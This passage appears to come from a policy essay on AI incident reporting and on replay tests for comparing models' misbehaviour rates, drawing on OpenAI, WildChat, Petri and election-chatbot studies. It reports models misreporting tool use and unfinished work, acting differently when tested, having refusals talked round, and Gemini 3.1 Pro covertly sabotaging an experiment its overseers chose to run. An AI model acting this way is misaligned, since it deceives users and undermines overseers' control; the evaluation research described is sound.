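Matias and Zhang's memo responds to New York's law, not to GovAI, but its objections apply to many proposals aimed at frontier developers. They argue that rules based on the computing power used to train a model don't account for how much autonomy an agent has or which tools it can use. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding certain results, can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. An investigator would therefore need network logs and other records that the model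 can't edit, as well as the model's own account of what it did.

### Safe harbour or public rankings

A *safe harbour* protects a company from some of the legal consequences of reporting an incident in good faith. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record which safeguards failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. The case for a safe harbour is that these details would help other developers prevent the next incident but would also help anyone suing the company.

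Penalties can discourage developers from reporting incidents. Suppose a developer finds an incident that outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering. Reporting it would cost $10 million in penalties, and getting caught hiding it would cost $30 million. The expected cost of hiding it is 20% of $30 million, or $6 million, so a company that cared only about money would stay silent. Reporting would become cheaper than hiding if a safe harbour reduced its cost to $4 million, or if investigators raised the chance of discovery above one in three.

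Governments can therefore use safe harbours and outside inspection together. A small reduction in penalties may be enough to encourage reporting if investigators are likely to find hidden incidents, but the reduction has to be much larger if nobody inspects the company.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends safe harbours because developers are reluctant to disclose information that increases their legal risk. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. The deposit would give them a financial reason to keep reporting even when no incident had become public.

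US officials have recently moved towards this approach. In October, the task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification. In November, according to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an unnamed official said the task force had urged agencies to cap regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that AI companies would report serious security incidents. The official statement that The Express Tribune quotes was narrower and mentioned legal protection only for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies.

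If a safe harbour covers victims' claims as well as regulators' fines, people harmed by an AI system could lose compensation because the developer reported the incident. A company could also report an incident that was about to become public just to gain the protection. The protection should therefore cover only prompt and complete reports, exclude deliberate concealment, and leave victims free to sue using evidence from other sources.

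Confidential reports also do little to help customers choose a safer product. Publishing comparisons gives companies a reason to improve, as New York's hospitals had when the state named the worst performers. But the hospitals' experience shows that people also change their behavior to improve their figures, and an AI developer has far more control over its figures than a surgeon does. A ranking based on today's voluntary reports would mainly reward companies that refuse more work, search less for incidents or define them narrowly.

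*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses how mandatory and voluntary channels can work together. It also distinguishes reporting systems run by regulators from those run by other government agencies. AI incident reporting could use both kinds. Developers would send detailed accounts of what went wrong to an agency that cannot punish them, while a regulator would publish audited figures like those in the specimen.

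Each confidential report should still add one to the developer's public count. Otherwise, a company could keep its worst incidents out of its rate by reporting them confidentially. The regulator should also give no protection for false exposure figures, hidden exclusions or unreported changes of definition, because companies don't need forgiveness for those to learn from an accident.

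## Giving every developer's model the same conversations

A replay test avoids most of the difficulties with developers' own records by creating new ones under identical conditions. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with a chatbot and strip out anything that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, which removes the chatbot's reply and everything that followed.
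3. Have each model write a new reply to the text that remains.
4. Have one judge, usually another language model, grade all the replies against the same definitions.
5. Divide each model's bad replies by the number of conversations, and compare the rates.

Every model gets the same users and tasks, so their deployment mixes cannot differ. The test is in effect direct standardisation with the sample as the common mix, except that every model has data in every stratum. Using one judge also keeps the definition of an incident and the amount of searching the same for every model. The judge will still misclassify some conversations.

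Using the same conversations also reduces the role of chance. Suppose that in 10,000 conversations one model gives 300 bad replies and another gives 240, and that both fail in 200 of the same conversations. Those 200 don't help tell the models apart, so the comparison depends on the 100 conversations in which only the first model failed and the 40 in which only the second did. That difference is about five standard errors. If the models had answered separate sets of conversations, the same totals would differ by only 2.6 standard errors.

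A replay test shows whose model behaves better on the same task, which is one of the three questions people ask about safety. The result still depends on the conversations sampled, just as a standardised rate depends on the mix chosen.

### How well replays predict real use

OpenAI developed the method, which it calls deployment simulation, to forecast how a new model would behave before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They took conversations users had with one model, replayed them with its successor, and used a grader to measure 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and false claims about having used a tool. They then ran the same grader on the successor's real conversations to see how accurate the forecasts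 were.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the replay's forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Both the replay and OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, made predictions for 13 of these changes. The replay was right about 12 of them and the usual tests were right about 7.

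For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. The replay also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own users. The results should have matched its real behaviour, so any gap must have come from differences between the test set-up and the live product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without the differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since corrected what it thinks was the main fault, but an outsider testing a company's model can't see how the live product runs, so they may not be able to make the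 same correction.

### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders also lack the conversations, because developers generally can't share their users' chats. The main public substitute is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants agreed to have their chats published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether such old conversations could still predict how current models behave. They replayed about 100,000 of them with five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, and graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Both authors work at OpenAI, so they could compare the results with rates in real ChatGPT use, estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

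The WildChat rates were typically within about a factor of three of the real ones, and 95% were within a factor of 11. The most common misbehaviours were thousands of times as common as the rarest, so a test with threefold errors can easily distinguish frequent problems from rare ones.

WildChat is worse at telling models apart. For each kind of misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their WildChat rates and again by their real rates. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Two rankings of five models would have roughly this correlation if they differed only in swapping first and third place. Williams and colleagues found that comparing WildChat rates identified the better of two OpenAI models 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

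Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done, as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold that they report across all eight kinds, since six of the eight are agent-related. They describe the larger figure as based on "raw" errors, so it may come from a few categories with almost no cases in WildChat, where the ratio of two rates can become enormous. It is still believable that errors were larger for agent-related misbehaviour, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were only a greeting.

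Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which can reveal whether the model knew a statement was false. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact.

### A threefold error and a twofold difference

Suppose replaying WildChat conversations produces 10 bad replies per 100,000 from Developer A's model and 20 from Developer B's. If the test overstates both rates threefold, the real rates are 3.3 and 6.7, and B's is still twice A's because the shared error cancels out. But if the test understates A's rate threefold and overstates B's threefold, the real rates are 30 and 6.7, so A's is 4.5 times B's. If the errors are reversed, B's rate is 18 times A's.

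Most cases fall between these extremes, depending on how closely the two models' errors are correlated. If a threefold error is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, and ρ is the correlation, then:

standard deviation of the log ratio = ln 3 × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

The last column of the table assumes that B's real rate is twice A's, that the errors follow a normal distribution, and that the sample is large enough to ignore chance.

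| Correlation between the errors | Typical error in the ratio | Chance of ranking A and B correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7-fold | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3-fold | 74% |
| 0.8 | 2-fold | 84% |
| 0.9 | 1.6-fold | 92% |
| 1 | None | 100% |

The typical error in the ratio is larger than the claimed difference unless the correlation is at least about 0.8. The test is much more reliable for larger differences. If B's real rate were ten times A's, the test would rank them correctly 98% of the time even with a correlation of 0.5.

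Some errors should affect all models in much the same way, such as those caused by outdated conversations or a judge that is too strict. Others affect only one model, for example when testers run it with the wrong settings or the judge likes its style. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues, which used recent ChatGPT conversations, contain examples of both:

| Misbehaviour and models | Replay, per 100,000 replies | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Change in replay | Change in real use |
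|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 37.6 to 36.5 | 56.0 to 63.4 | × 0.97 | × 1.13 |
| Hate, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 12.2 to 20.2 | 11.4 to 38.0 | × 1.7 | × 3.3 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 56.2 to 37.8 | 53.0 to 88.7 | × 0.67 | × 1.7 |

The replay greatly underestimated harassment for both models, so most of the error cancelled and the ratio between their rates was only 17% off. For sexual content, the replay's estimate was nearly right for GPT-5.1 but less than half the real rate for GPT-5.2. It therefore showed a large improvement when the behaviour had become much more common.

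These models all come from one company and share a judge, a test set-up and much of their training. Errors may well be less alike for models from different companies, so a twofold difference between two developers on one kind of misbehaviour is a reason to investigate, but not enough to rank them.

### Fifteen models from four developers

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers, including OpenAI, by giving them 10,000 WildChat prompts. Developers disagree about what their models should refuse, so Sheahan and Carroll dropped the list of 19 misbehaviours and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned.

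They compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and tries to draw out serious misbehaviour. For the eleven models that appeared in both, the rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

The agreement is surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats, while Petri tests for deception, sabotage and other serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts and poor judgment about when to refuse, in which case neither test reveals much about rare and dangerous behaviour.

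The models' ages may also explain part of the agreement between the two tests. Both showed similar trends over time, so they could agree closely just by ranking newer models above older ones. But a customer usually has to choose between rival models of about the same age, and agreement across several generations is weaker evidence that the tests can tell those rivals apart.

Another concern is that an OpenAI model judged OpenAI's models against their competitors, which Sheahan and Carroll compare to "marking its own homework". The judge did not know which model had written each reply, but it could still prefer replies that follow OpenAI's policies. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the test with o3 as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same preferences. The match with Petri, a tool built by Anthropic, is more reassuring, because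 a strong bias towards OpenAI should have made the two orders differ. Using judges from several developers and checking them against human graders would be better still.

The conversations could favour OpenAI as well. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, which wrote all the earlier replies in each conversation. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts how other companies' models behave as well as it does for OpenAI's. Only those companies can check, because checking requires their real incident rates. If each developer compared predictions from the same public conversations with its own records and published the error, readers would know how far to trust the comparison.

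### What a replay leaves out

People change how they use a chatbot when it improves. Someone who trusts a new model may stop checking its code or let it handle payments, and conversations recorded with an older model don't reflect these changes. New features, world events and the time of year also change what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that a single model's rate of misbehaviour varied from week to week, often by more than the change from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation.

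A replay also covers only one reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT. Agents are harder to replay, because a single task can involve hundreds of actions, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Testers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, where it could do the damage they are trying to predict, so they have to simulate those systems.

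OpenAI tried this with about 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees, using a second model to simulate the result of each command. Another model then had to say which of two runs was real, and at first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to networks. An outside tester would need these materials for every developer being compared, but would have few of them.

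Simulated tools also can't show the full consequences of an action. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with made-up responses from any tool that could change something. The tests catch faulty tool calls before they reach customers, but don't test side effects or how the underlying systems behave. Similarly, a replay could count attempts to delete the wrong file, but not how many files a customer would lose.

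Filters and other safeguards outside the model can reverse a ranking. Suppose Developer A's model gives 100 bad replies per 100,000 and its filter blocks 90% of them, while B's gives 40 and its filter blocks half. B would rank better in a replay without the filters, but A's customers would see 10 bad replies per 100,000 and B's would see 20. Sheahan and Carroll ran the five OpenAI models with their usual safeguards. They tested the 15 models through developers' APIs, however, which may not have the same protections as the consumer products.

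Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls a key issue for tests of alignment. Replayed conversations are less prone to this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and, according to OpenAI, to 5.1% of replayed ones. Those conversations were recent, though, and a model might more easily recognise a replayed chat from 2023 as a test.

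Finally, a replay will usually miss rare disasters. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of risky conversations and then correcting for it. For example, testers could replay every conversation about hacking and 1% of the others, and count each failure in the second group 100 times. This would help with known risks, but not with dangers that come from abilities no earlier model had.

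### Identical questions, different products

In a test commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, researchers put the same questions to seven AI products before the US midterm elections in November 2026. McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, explains that the researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions resembled what voters ask.

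In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's story, reports that part of the research used Anthropic's interface for programmers. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through that interface with those on the web and found them similar.

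The objection is reasonable in principle, because Anthropic had recently changed the default instructions on its website to improve Claude's responses to requests for voting advice, and a test that bypassed the website might miss such a change. An earlier election test also used programmers' interfaces, and its organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that such interfaces don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. But the choice of interface would have to account for about 70% of Claude's wrong answers to explain the whole gap between its error rate and ChatGPT's. The nonprofit's check makes that unlikely, but the check was internal, and publishing it would let readers judge for themselves.

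Products can also change during a test. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI switched from writing summaries to listing links around February 2, 2026, partway through a study of voters' questions. The change was greater for questions about elections. A tester who questioned one product in January and another in February could mistake a change of format for a difference between companies, so it is best to question every product in the same week.

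The choice of questions and grading rules also has a large effect. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. The nonprofit's test found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its questions. The tests covered different products, but differences in questions and grading probably explain much of a gap that wide. It would therefore be unfair to compare a product's score in one test with a rival's score in the other.

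NPR also tested five chatbots by posing as voters with different political views. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, including a claim that the user was in a hurry, all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. This shows that four of the chatbots' refusals were easy to get around, but not how often users get around them. OpenAI said the experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September included requests for advice on whom or what to vote for.

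### Developers testing one another's models

The safety tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 covered more than refusals. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, and neither company's models did best on every test. The Claude models were better at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's training. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best on the tests for scheming. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models harder to misuse than general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

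The companies switched off some safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run, and OpenAI said it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons". One of its tests shows why identical prompts can be unfair. OpenAI's testers had searched for conversations that made its own models break their instructions, and then replayed those conversations with Claude. This gave Claude an advantage, and it might have done worse on prompts developed by attacking Claude. A random sample of ordinary conversations doesn't have this bias, because nobody picked them to make a particular model fail.

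*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later tested models from six developers, using Petri to place them in fictional jobs that might lead them to misbehave. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that its colleagues have decided to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered in one run. The other ten models took no covert action in their combined 200 runs.

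Chance can't explain the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the models that never sabotaged the experiment. But Lynch and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking, because they refined the scenario mainly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models might sabotage the experiment in a slightly different scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. Twenty runs are too few to judge smaller gaps. For example, GPT-5.5 interfered openly in 7 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 5, a difference that could easily be chance.

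Petri's auditor reacts to what each model does, so the models start from the same scenario but don't have the same conversation. This lets the auditor follow a model through a long task, which a replay of one reply can't do. It also means the auditor may push one model harder than another.

OpenAI and Anthropic may repeat their exchange. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that they were close to an agreement. If they replayed a random sample of each company's conversations through both companies' models, they could see whether each model does better on conversations from its own users, which a test based only on WildChat can't show.
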